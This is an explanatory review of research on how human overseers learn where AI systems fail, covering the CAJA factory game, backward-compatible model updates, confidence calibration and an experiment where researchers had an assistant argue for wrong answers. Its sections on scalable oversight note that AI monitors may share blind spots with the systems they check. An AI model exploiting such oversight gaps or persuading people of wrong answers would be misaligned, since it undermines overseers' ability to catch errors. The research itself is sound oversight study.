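# How human overseers learn where an AI system's competence ends, and how long that knowledge lasts

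## What it means to know where an AI system fails

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. An overseer seldom has time to redo all of the system's work, so must choose which outputs to accept and which to check. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented but realistic example of a doctor who decides what care patients get after they leave hospital. An AI model predicts whether each patient will return within 30 days. If a patient seems likely to return, the doctor can enrol them in a support programme, which is expensive but reduces that likelihood. The model is right about 95% of the time.

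On each case she can accept the prediction, or set it aside and work the case out herself. If she accepts a wrong prediction, a patient who needed support goes home without it, or a costly place goes to someone who would have been fine. If she overrides a correct one, she wastes her time and may end up with a worse answer. After a year she has learned that she can trust the model on elderly patients, so she can accept those predictions and spend her attention on everyone else.

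### The error boundary

What the doctor has found is a stretch of the model's error boundary, the division between the inputs on which it is right and those on which it is wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a companion paper, define it as a function:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

Here x is the input (a patient's record), h(x) is the model's output (will return, or will not), and f gives T where the output is correct and F where it is not. The doctor's mental model is her guess at f. In its simplest form it is a rule, m : x′ → {T, F}, that sorts patients by whether she trusts the AI's prediction for them. A more refined rule would give a probability and take into account what the model predicted and how confident it was.

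Psychologists use "mental model" more broadly. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, include everything a person believes about an AI and expects from working with it. The beliefs about failure matter most for deciding what to check. In the paper's examples, doctors need to know which patient groups and diseases the AI predicts well, and drivers need to know when to take over from a driving assistant.

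The prime in x′ indicates that these are the features the human can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. The doctor may know that a patient never takes his tablets, which is missing from the electronic record, while the model may pick up a trend in test results that she has overlooked. If the model's mistakes depend on something hidden from her, they will look random to her however long she works with it.

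The error boundary is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates the patients the model predicts will return from those it predicts will not. Anyone with access to the model can trace its decision boundary by entering patient records and noting the predictions. Tracing the error boundary also requires finding out which patients actually returned.

Average accuracy is a different thing again. It tells the doctor how often the model fails and leaves out where. Suppose two models each make predictions for 2,000 patients, half of them elderly (the figures are made up for illustration):

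| | 1,000 elderly patients | 1,000 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 right | 900 right |
| Model B | 950 right | 950 right |

Both models are right on 1,900 of 2,000 patients, or 95%, so a purchasing department comparing accuracy figures would see no difference between them. But assume the doctor has time to work through half the cases and gets those right. With model A, she checks the younger patients and catches all 100 errors. With model B, choosing patients by age is no better than choosing at random, so she will catch about 50 errors and miss about 50.

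Bansal and colleagues name two properties that make a boundary learnable. A parsimonious boundary has a short description. For example, "wrong on young patients with low blood pressure" is shorter than the same rule with a second, unrelated group added. With a non-stochastic boundary, the model always errs inside the described region and never outside it. Model A's boundary, described by age alone, is parsimonious but stochastic, since the model still gets nine in ten younger patients right. If all its errors fell on young patients with low blood pressure, and the doctor knew that, she could check far fewer people and still catch every mistake.

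These definitions fit a classifier best, because its answers are either right or wrong. A chatbot's essay or a coding agent's work can be partly right, and no short list of features describes everything people might ask for. The idea of a boundary still applies to such systems, but the boundary is harder to draw.

### Reliance and calibration

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output. Overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and industrial controls, where Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, made "appropriate reliance" the aim of design. They describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who put the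 benefits of automated controllers at risk by rejecting them. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so an operator can trust a system without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on.

How often a person accepts an AI's output is little evidence of what that person knows about where it fails. A doctor who accepted every prediction of a 95% accurate model would act on correct output 95% of the time without knowing where the model fails. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that a person may agree with an AI only because they had already reached the same answer. Researchers have partly addressed this with a stricter test. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) credit the test to Schemmer and colleagues and report that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed used it. Participants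 commit to an answer before they see the AI's. When only one of the two answers is right, researchers check whether participants switch to the AI's answer if it is correct and keep their own if it is not.

That comes much closer to testing whether people can tell good output from bad. It still cannot show how they do it, since someone may stick to their own answer either from knowing the subject or from knowing the AI. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, so the review offers little direct evidence about people like the doctor.

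Calibration is the match between a system's actual reliability and the reliability that a person believes it has or that the system reports. If a model is right 95% of the time, a doctor who believes this is well calibrated overall. But if she expects the same accuracy for every patient, she has no reason to check the model's output for one patient before another. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that varies with the machine's particular function or mode. They also describe temporal specificity, which is trust that follows changes in the machine's ability over time. Knowing an error boundary requires both kinds of specificity, which a single number for overall trust doesn't capture.

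### Knowing the subject, knowing the tool and knowing the failures

People tend to call a good overseer "experienced" or "expert", and the words blur together different kinds of knowledge.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject matter, in this case medicine. It matters because a subtle error or a misleading claim looks fine to someone who does not know the field. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a rapid review of the skills researchers need to use language models, found that the competency studies reported most often was domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs.

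Tool experience is time spent with a particular system. People learn from it how to enter a record, how to phrase a request and what the numbers on the screen mean. Boundary knowledge is narrower and means knowing which of the system's outputs are likely to be wrong.

A person can have domain expertise, tool experience or boundary knowledge without having the others. A cardiologist using the readmission model for the first time has domain expertise but no boundary knowledge. She could spot a bad prediction if she worked through the case, but she does not yet know which cases to work through. A clerk who has entered records into the model for three years, but never learns which patients were readmitted, has tool experience and perhaps nothing more. A hospital statistician who has compared last year's predictions with the readmission records may know the boundary better than either of them,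 despite lacking the medical expertise to treat patients.

Research measures do not always separate domain knowledge, a habit of checking, and familiarity with AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) scores "in-domain expertise" from 28 survey items, four for each of seven skill areas. The four items cover years of experience, how often the person uses the skill without AI, confidence in their own ability, and how often they use AI for the skill. Someone can therefore get a higher domain expertise score by using AI more. The items correlate with one another, but if high scorers turned out to supervise AI well, we could not tell from the score which of the three was responsible. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests of competence with generative AI, more usefully treats knowledge and use of AI as one domain and reliance calibration as another. It observes that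 a person may verify outputs with discipline while lacking detailed technical knowledge.

The distinction matters in practice because organisations have to choose who oversees an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, lists both domain experts and people specifically trained to monitor AI as possible overseers. In this framework, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations. That sounds like knowing where those systems fail, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the article does not specify well how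 much understanding is enough.

### Oversight of work that nobody can fully check

Given enough time, the doctor could work through any case herself, but many overseers cannot. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people supervise AI on work they cannot fully check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions of scalable oversight that address different problems. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, which concerns having too much work to check. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which concerns work that is too hard to check. Some researchers now call the second problem "amplified oversight" to avoid confusion.

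Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before that output exceeds expert understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A reviewer who can read only a tenth of that code, chosen at random, will see about a tenth of the faults. A reviewer who knows where the system tends to go wrong can find a much larger share, for the same reason that model A was easier to supervise than model B.

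Most proposals for overseeing the harder work bring in more AI. One system criticises another's answer, or two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, or a system splits the task into parts small enough for a person to assess. Each still relies on human judgement at some point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that the existing schemes assume a person can judge every part clearly and correctly, even though experts will still disagree about some parts of a difficult research question. Splitting a task helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but someone still has to know which parts are easier.

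An AI's own confidence can sometimes show where it is likely to fail, and so partly substitute for an overseer's good mental model of the system. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and human raters check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. Overall, the AI's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 80.6% for the humans' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, the humans were more accurate, at 71.3% to 60.5%. Sending the humans only those sentences raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%.

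A similar division of labour worked less well on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gained 0.4 percentage points. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right. They also warn that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it checks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found some support for this. On safety-related questions, two AI models' errors overlapped more with each other than with human errors. Groups of three unaided raters were right, and the AI wrong, on 12.7% of the questions. Always choosing correctly between the group and the AI would have given 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for the AI alone. Automatic methods for making that choice captured almost none of the gain on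 average.

Showing people the AI's suggestions did not help them find its mistakes either. Shi and colleagues report that, on questions the AI got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% among unaided raters and 20.6% among those who saw three candidate answers from the model. The comparison is observational, so the suggestions may not account for all of the drop. The raters came from the "AI-tasker" pool of Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, and it is still unknown whether people familiar with this model's tendencies would have been better at resisting its suggestions. But even when AI helps with checking, someone still has to be able to tell when to doubt it.

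Overseers have different opportunities to learn where a system fails. The doctor had a year of cases and learned what happened to her patients. Other overseers get a briefing or a few examples, or work for years without anyone telling them which answers were wrong.

The other question is how long the knowledge lasts. In the doctor's story, the developer later replaces her model with one that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and nobody tells her. Suppose that, of 2,000 patients, the old model got 100 wrong, all of them younger people whose cases she checked, and the new one gets 40 wrong, all of them elderly. She caught every error before the update, but now 40 patients get the wrong decision because she still trusts the model on elderly patients. When Bansal and colleagues staged this kind of update in a simulated factory, human-AI teams scored lower with the more accurate AI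 than with no update.

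## A factory game: learning an AI's errors, then losing track of them after an update

Bansal and colleagues used CAJA, an online game set in a simulated factory, to study how people learn where an AI fails when they start knowing nothing about it. Unlike a doctor, a player has no subject expertise to rely on.

### How the game works

The player works on an assembly line and decides whether each object that comes past is defective. The objects are box-like and differ in features such as colour, shape and size. Each round has four steps:

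1. A new object appears, say a small blue square.
2. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends a label, "defective" or "not defective".
3. The player either accepts the recommendation or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right label.
4. The player sees the result and the game adjusts her pay.

Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one loses 16. Computing neither earns nor loses money, and this zero payoff represents the time a person would spend doing the work herself. Players know from the start that Marvin is right 80% of the time.

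The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so players could not get better at spotting defects with practice. They could learn which objects Marvin was likely to get wrong, because its errors followed a rule based on an object's appearance, such as "blue and square". Players had to discover the rule from the results of each round.

The payoffs make this knowledge the only route to a good score. If Marvin has a probability p of being right about an object, accepting earns on average

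4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

That is positive only when p is above 0.8, which is Marvin's overall accuracy. A player who always accepts earns zero on average, the same as one who always computes. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails can accept the 80 good recommendations in every 100 and compute the rest, earning 320 cents, or 3.2 cents an object.

### How workers learned Marvin's errors

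Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They measured regret, the gap between what a worker earned and what someone with perfect knowledge of Marvin's errors would have earned. Average regret fell over the rounds. Bansal's doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), covers the same experiments and adds that regret reached zero for most workers.

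One worker's log of 100 rounds helps show how this happened. Marvin was wrong on small circles of any colour and right on everything else. Early on, the worker accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle and lost 16 cents. She then began overriding Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its answers about small blue ones and lost money several more times. She eventually learned to override those too, but then made another mistake on a small red circle. She seemed to put the two lessons together only after that, distrusting Marvin on all small circles, and she played perfectly from then on.

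Bansal and colleagues describe her early rule, "small red circles", as overfitted, meaning that it missed some of the cases where Marvin failed. An over-generalised rule, such as distrusting all small shapes, would have led her to compute many labels that Marvin had right. Overfitting costs more in this game, at 16 cents per mistake, while each unnecessary compute forgoes only 4 cents. She made most of her wrong decisions before about round 45, which is a lot of practice for learning a two-word rule with no exceptions, given feedback every round.

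Bansal and colleagues left the lowest-scoring quarter of workers out of the averages to remove those who were clicking without trying. But an honest worker who never figured out the rule would get a low score too. The results are good evidence that people can learn an error boundary, but they don't measure how many would fail to, which an employer choosing overseers would want to know.

In one experiment in the thesis, workers who correctly described when Marvin was wrong scored highest, followed by those whose descriptions were partly correct. The researchers graded the descriptions as correct, partial, unsure or wrong without looking at the scores.

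### Which errors are easy to learn

To test whether a simpler error pattern helped workers, Bansal and colleagues compared a single rule for when the AI erred ("red and square") with a pair of alternatives ("red and square, or small and circle"). Workers scored higher with the single rule. They also generally did worse when more features were visible.

This may be because the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 different rules of the "red and square" type, and seven features allow 84. If Marvin's errors follow two such rules at once, there are 66 possible pairs with three features and 3,486 with seven. Players don't go through the possibilities one by one, but each extra feature can coincide with the errors by chance and mislead them, as colour misled the worker above.

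For a given number of features, scores rose as a single rule gained conditions, for example from "red and square" to "small, red and square". Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific, but their workshop paper describes rules with fewer conditions as easier to learn. The effect of a longer rule is therefore less clear than the harm from adding a second alternative.

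The researchers also varied stochasticity, which is how loosely the errors follow the rule. They ran four versions, each with three visible features and a two-part rule:

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the rule | Marvin's error rate on all other objects | Did workers learn? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 70% | 0% | Yes, with more difficulty |
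| 85% | 15% | Hardly |

The share of workers who made the right decision climbed towards 100% over the game in the first three versions, but stayed close to 50% in the last.

Errors outside the rule make the rule harder to learn, because they look like evidence for some other rule, and they also make it less worth learning. In the first three versions, accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the rule always earned 4 cents. In the last version, it earned an average of 1 cent (20 × 0.85 − 16), so a worker who gave up and computed everything lost little. The flat result may therefore partly reflect people deciding that learning wasn't worth it. Whatever the explanation, the result matters for oversight because few real models have a large region where they never fail.

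### What happened after an update

To study updates, Bansal and colleagues lengthened the game to 150 rounds. At round 75 they replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. Workers got one of three replacements:

- With the same error boundary, Marvin's remaining errors still followed the old rule.
- With a compatible boundary, the rule became narrower, for example changing from blue squares to small blue squares. Marvin made no errors that it would not have made before.
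- With an incompatible boundary, the new rule took in objects that Marvin used to get right.

Team scores improved after the compatible update. After the incompatible update, they fell while workers learned the new boundary, then levelled off again. During the disruption, workers with the 85% accurate Marvin did worse than they would have with the old 80% version.

That last comparison is weaker than it sounds. According to Bansal's thesis, no group played all 150 rounds without an update. The researchers instead extrapolated from scores in the earlier experiments, assuming that workers had nothing left to learn by round 75. The incompatible update did more harm than the graph shows if workers would have kept improving, and less if they would have grown tired and careless. The graph also has no numbers on its score axis, so the size of the loss is unknown.

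### Measuring compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's expectations. Let h₁ be the old model and h₂ the new one. Let m(x) be true if the user trusts the AI on input x, and A(x, u) be true if u is the right action for x. An update is locally compatible with that user if, for every x,

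[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

Wherever she trusted the old model and it was right, the new model is right too, so she can carry on as before without running into new errors.

A product may have thousands of users, each with a different mental model, and the developer may know none of them. Global compatibility therefore leaves the user out of the definition. For every x,

A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

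A globally compatible update is right wherever the old model was right, which makes it locally compatible for everyone. This is hard to achieve in practice, so Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score that measures how close an update comes:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that the old model got right).

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. Each case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a regression, which lowers the score.

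The game's payoffs can put a price on regressions. Take a player who knows the old Marvin perfectly, and suppose an update raises its accuracy from 80% to 85% with a compatibility score of 0.9. Nobody tells her about the update, so she keeps her old mental model. This is how 100 objects turn out:

| | 80 objects where she accepts | 20 objects where she computes |
|---|---|---|
| New Marvin right | 72 | 13 |
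| New Marvin wrong | 8 | 7 |

She earns 4 cents on each of 72 objects and loses 16 on each of 8. That comes to 288 − 128 = 160 cents, or 1.6 cents an object, half of what she earned before. Eight of the new Marvin's 15 errors fall where she had learned to trust it. She doesn't benefit from 13 of its improvements because she still computes those labels herself.

If she knew the new boundary perfectly, she would earn 3.4 cents an object. The update therefore raises earnings by 0.2 cents an object for a player who has learned the new errors, but lowers them by 1.6 cents for a player who doesn't know the errors have changed. Her old knowledge is still better than none, because a player who accepted everything would now earn 1 cent an object. But if 12 or more of the 15 errors fell on objects where she trusted Marvin, she would earn more by accepting everything.

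A high compatibility score can be falsely reassuring. The doctor's new model gets right 1,860 of the 1,900 cases the old model got right, a score of about 0.98, but all 40 of its errors are for patients whose predictions she accepts without checking. Two very accurate models are bound to have a high score because they make so few errors of any kind. The doctor would learn more from the share of the new model's errors that fall where she trusts it, which is 40 out of 40 for her and 8 out of 15 for the player.

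### Training a new model to keep its old successes

Outside the game, Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times for each of three prediction tasks. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). In predicting hospital deaths, the AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

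| Prediction task | Type of model | AUC, old to new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convicted person reoffend? | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
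| | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

The new model was better every time, but it always got many cases wrong that the old one had got right. The worst result was for logistic regression predicting hospital deaths, where a score of 0.40 meant that the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

That figure is too extreme to be typical of deployed products. A new model with so many regressions can match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. AUC can improve even when accuracy falls, because it measures ranking. Few hospitals would deploy a model that weak, or one trained on 200 patients. The experiment is better evidence that more data does not guarantee compatibility than of how bad real updates are.

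Standard training has no safeguard against regressions because the old model plays no part in it. The developer adjusts the new model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. For yes-or-no predictions the usual choice is the log loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Here y is the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p is the probability that the new model gives to yes. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

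L_c = L + λD,

where D equals L if the old model got the example right, and 0 if it did not. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily to penalise new errors. At λ = 1, a mistake on an example that the old model got right counts double. In effect, the developer retrains on the same data but gives the old model's successes more weight.

That weight detracts from whatever else the new model could learn. In the experiments, developers could raise compatibility a fair amount without losing much predictive performance, but pushing it close to 1 reduced performance much more. Two other versions of the penalty rewarded the new model for matching the old model's probabilities, one on every example and the other only where the old model was right. Both gave a worse trade-off between compatibility and performance, and the first also encouraged the new model to copy the old model's mistakes.

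The penalty protects all of the old model's successes, including ones that a particular user never relied on. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) instead studied whether fitting updates to individual users could improve the trade-off. This returns to local compatibility and requires the developer to know something about each user.

An overseer cannot retrain the model and may not be able to tell what an update has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this "update opacity" and argues that it could slow the relearning seen in the game and so prolong the avoidable errors. People may also keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, as users often did in work by Zhang and colleagues cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025).

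### How far the game applies to language models

Marvin gives one of two answers, while a language model may write an essay or a program. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites the factory experiments as an example of research on conventional tools and says it is unclear how far such work extends to modern AI. There are reasons to expect a language model's error boundary to be much harder to learn than Marvin's.

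In the cleanest version of CAJA, "small circles" covered every error that Marvin made, but a language model's errors may not follow such a short rule. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such rules in 4,900 school mathematics problems, which they sorted by the skill each one required. They counted a skill as worth warning users about if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, only one skill met this standard, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors, so a user who memorised that pattern would not know where to expect the other 89%.

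The older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, covering 37.6% of its errors. As models improve, their remaining errors may become harder to describe, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and both are long out of date. Sorting the problems another way might reveal patterns that the skill labels don't capture.

It can also be harder to tell whether a rule applies when it doesn't depend on something visible, such as whether an object is small and round. Stringham and colleagues gave 20 people written descriptions of where GPT-3.5-turbo was strong and weak, then asked them to predict its failures. Their predictions improved overall, but their accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched questions to descriptions that fit poorly.

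Another difference is that CAJA's players found out immediately whether they had chosen well. Even with immediate feedback, people may be slow to change their minds about an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people saw AI answers about grammar, travel planning and images, with ten trials per topic. After each trial, they learned whether the AI was right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the rating did not change.

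Some of this stubbornness is reasonable. Suppose a person believes the AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get eight of ten answers right. By Bayes' rule, one more correct answer should raise her estimate only to 9/11, or about 82%, while a wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. Someone who thinks in round numbers would leave the rating unchanged after most correct answers. Biswas and colleagues found that ratings were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected, and they caution that people may change their minds slightly without changing their ratings.

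Those ratings were also about how often the AI would be right within a subject, which is easier to learn than which of its answers would be wrong. The worker looking for "small circles" made most of her mistakes in the first 45 or so rounds, and if she had stopped after ten, she would have had the wrong rule.

Anthis and colleagues came closer to testing whether people respond to where generative AI makes errors. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. They did not see the results of their own attempts until the end.

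Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. People may still have noticed the pattern, because someone who bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones could end up with the same average as someone who had not noticed it.

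Even the number of failures had little effect on bids. A participant who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate she had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual difference was 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own prompts, and doubts about their own skill may have lowered the higher bids.

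The lesson about updates carries over to other settings more easily than the evidence of learning does. The arithmetic in the worked example applies whenever a user trusts a system on certain kinds of cases and an update introduces new errors in them, whether the system labels boxes or writes software. The main difference is how soon the user discovers the errors. In the factory game, the first new error she accepted immediately cost her 16 cents, while someone who relies on a chatbot's summary of a contract may not discover a mistake until there is a dispute.

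## Learning from corrected answers, from uncorrected answers and from instruction

Players of the factory game learned from immediate corrections. Researchers have since tested, mostly in single-session experiments, how well corrections work with other kinds of AI and what people learn from uncorrected answers and from instruction.

### Learning to read a confidence score

Some AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. If the scores are well calibrated, an overseer can check the low-scoring answers first. But AI systems are often overconfident, so she may have to learn how often this system is right when it reports 90% confidence.

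In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn from experience how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. They recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. There were in fact equal numbers of each colour, so looking harder at the dots didn't help, and participants could do well only by learning how to interpret the AI's confidence.

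The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed one of four patterns:

| Pattern of confidence | Best rule | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

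Someone who followed the best rule from the start would have been right about 97% of the time. People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed pattern was much harder to learn, and 44% of participants in that group never learned it, meaning that their accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%. In the other groups, fewer than 15% failed by this standard.

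Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of what goes on in a participant's head. Let c be the confidence the AI displays and v the participant's own estimate of the chance that it is right. Then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is her baseline trust, which alone determines her estimate when the AI displays 50%. Her sensitivity to confidence, w, sets how much her estimate rises with the displayed confidence. If b = 0 and w = 1, her estimate equals the displayed confidence. If w is negative, she trusts the AI less as the displayed confidence rises.

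After each trial she subtracts her estimate v from the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). The result is her prediction error, and she shifts both b and w by some fraction of it. The shift in w also grows with the score's distance from 50%, and is zero at exactly 50%. Psychologists call this a Rescorla–Wagner rule, after a theory of how animals learn by conditioning.

At the start, a typical participant had b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so she gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it displayed 50% confidence and an 89% chance when it displayed 90%. If the AI then displays 90% and is wrong, her prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. At the average learning rates for the overconfident group, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. She would now give the AI an 82% chance of being right when it displays 90% and a 55% chance when it displays 50%. One confident mistake makes her only a little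 more wary, but the effect of several adds up. By trial 50, people in this group expected the AI to be right more often than wrong only when it displayed a confidence of about two-thirds or higher.

Those who failed to learn the reversed pattern ended with w close to zero, meaning they had learned to ignore the score but not to read it in reverse. In the fitted model, the successful learners changed w more than 30 times as fast as the others after the AI's wrong answers. This describes the difference between the groups but doesn't really explain it, because the learning rates come from the same judgements that separated the groups.

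A single cut-off on a visible number is easier to learn than a rule like "small circles", and this number was unusually informative. With experience, people can learn to adjust for a score that is consistently too high or too low, but experience helps little when the score is about the same for right and wrong answers, as it was for GPT-5-mini in the work by Xu and colleagues.

Even a good confidence score may not lead to better decisions. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 72 people used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI of comparable ability. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. This helped them trust the AI more where it was more reliable, but it did not make the joint predictions more accurate. Zhang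 and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. If a participant finds the same cases hard as the AI does, a low score gives her reason to distrust its answer, but her own answer is no better.

Chatbots often give no confidence score, so people judge an answer's reliability by its tone. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, readers take a plain statement as a confident one, and human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. Because developers use such ratings in training, a chatbot's tone may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

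### An assistant that is always wrong

A confidence score is at least a fixed signal, whereas a chatbot can generate arguments for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people learn about an adviser that does this.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each discussion. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. A helpful assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, a mixed assistant in two, and an unhelpful assistant in none. The researchers used the fifth conversation to test what the participant had concluded about the assistant from the first four.

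In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly and felt very sure about (95% on average). The assistant always argued against her, so anyone who followed it gave up a right answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. For comparison, some received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The figures are the share who followed the assistant on the fifth question:

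| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful one slightly more often, even though it had been wrong four times out of four. That slight difference could easily be chance.

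The first two experiments gave the same result for questions that participants were least sure about. With feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded participants 95% of the time, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

These participants had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, and because of that, 67% of them dropped a right answer they had been sure of. They had learned from four good answers how often to trust the assistant but not where it would fail, so their trust lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity.

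#### Why trust started high

People's trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to gain trust as they saw it perform well. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 50%.

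GPT-5's success rate in the first conversations was already 83%, which left little room for trust to grow. The rate was 90% after a helpful record, which is not a clear increase, and 55% after a mixed record. The 83% may be slightly too high as a starting point, because the adviser was arguing for the truth in most of those first conversations. A comparison that adjusted for this found a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may help somewhat.

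Li and Steyvers's learning rule suggests why an AI's wrong answers affect a person's trust more than its right ones. If she already expects the AI to be right, a right answer produces a small prediction error and barely changes her expectation, while a wrong answer produces a large one. Without feedback there is no prediction error, so her trust stays at its initial level.

People did notice some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, some participants disagreed with the assistant and received no feedback. The assistant won 81% of these arguments when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting an unhelpful assistant did not make participants more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

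#### What agreement can reveal

The design also removed one clue that people might use in real work, which is how often the AI agrees with them. Suppose an overseer is right with probability h and an AI with probability a, on questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree with probability

ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

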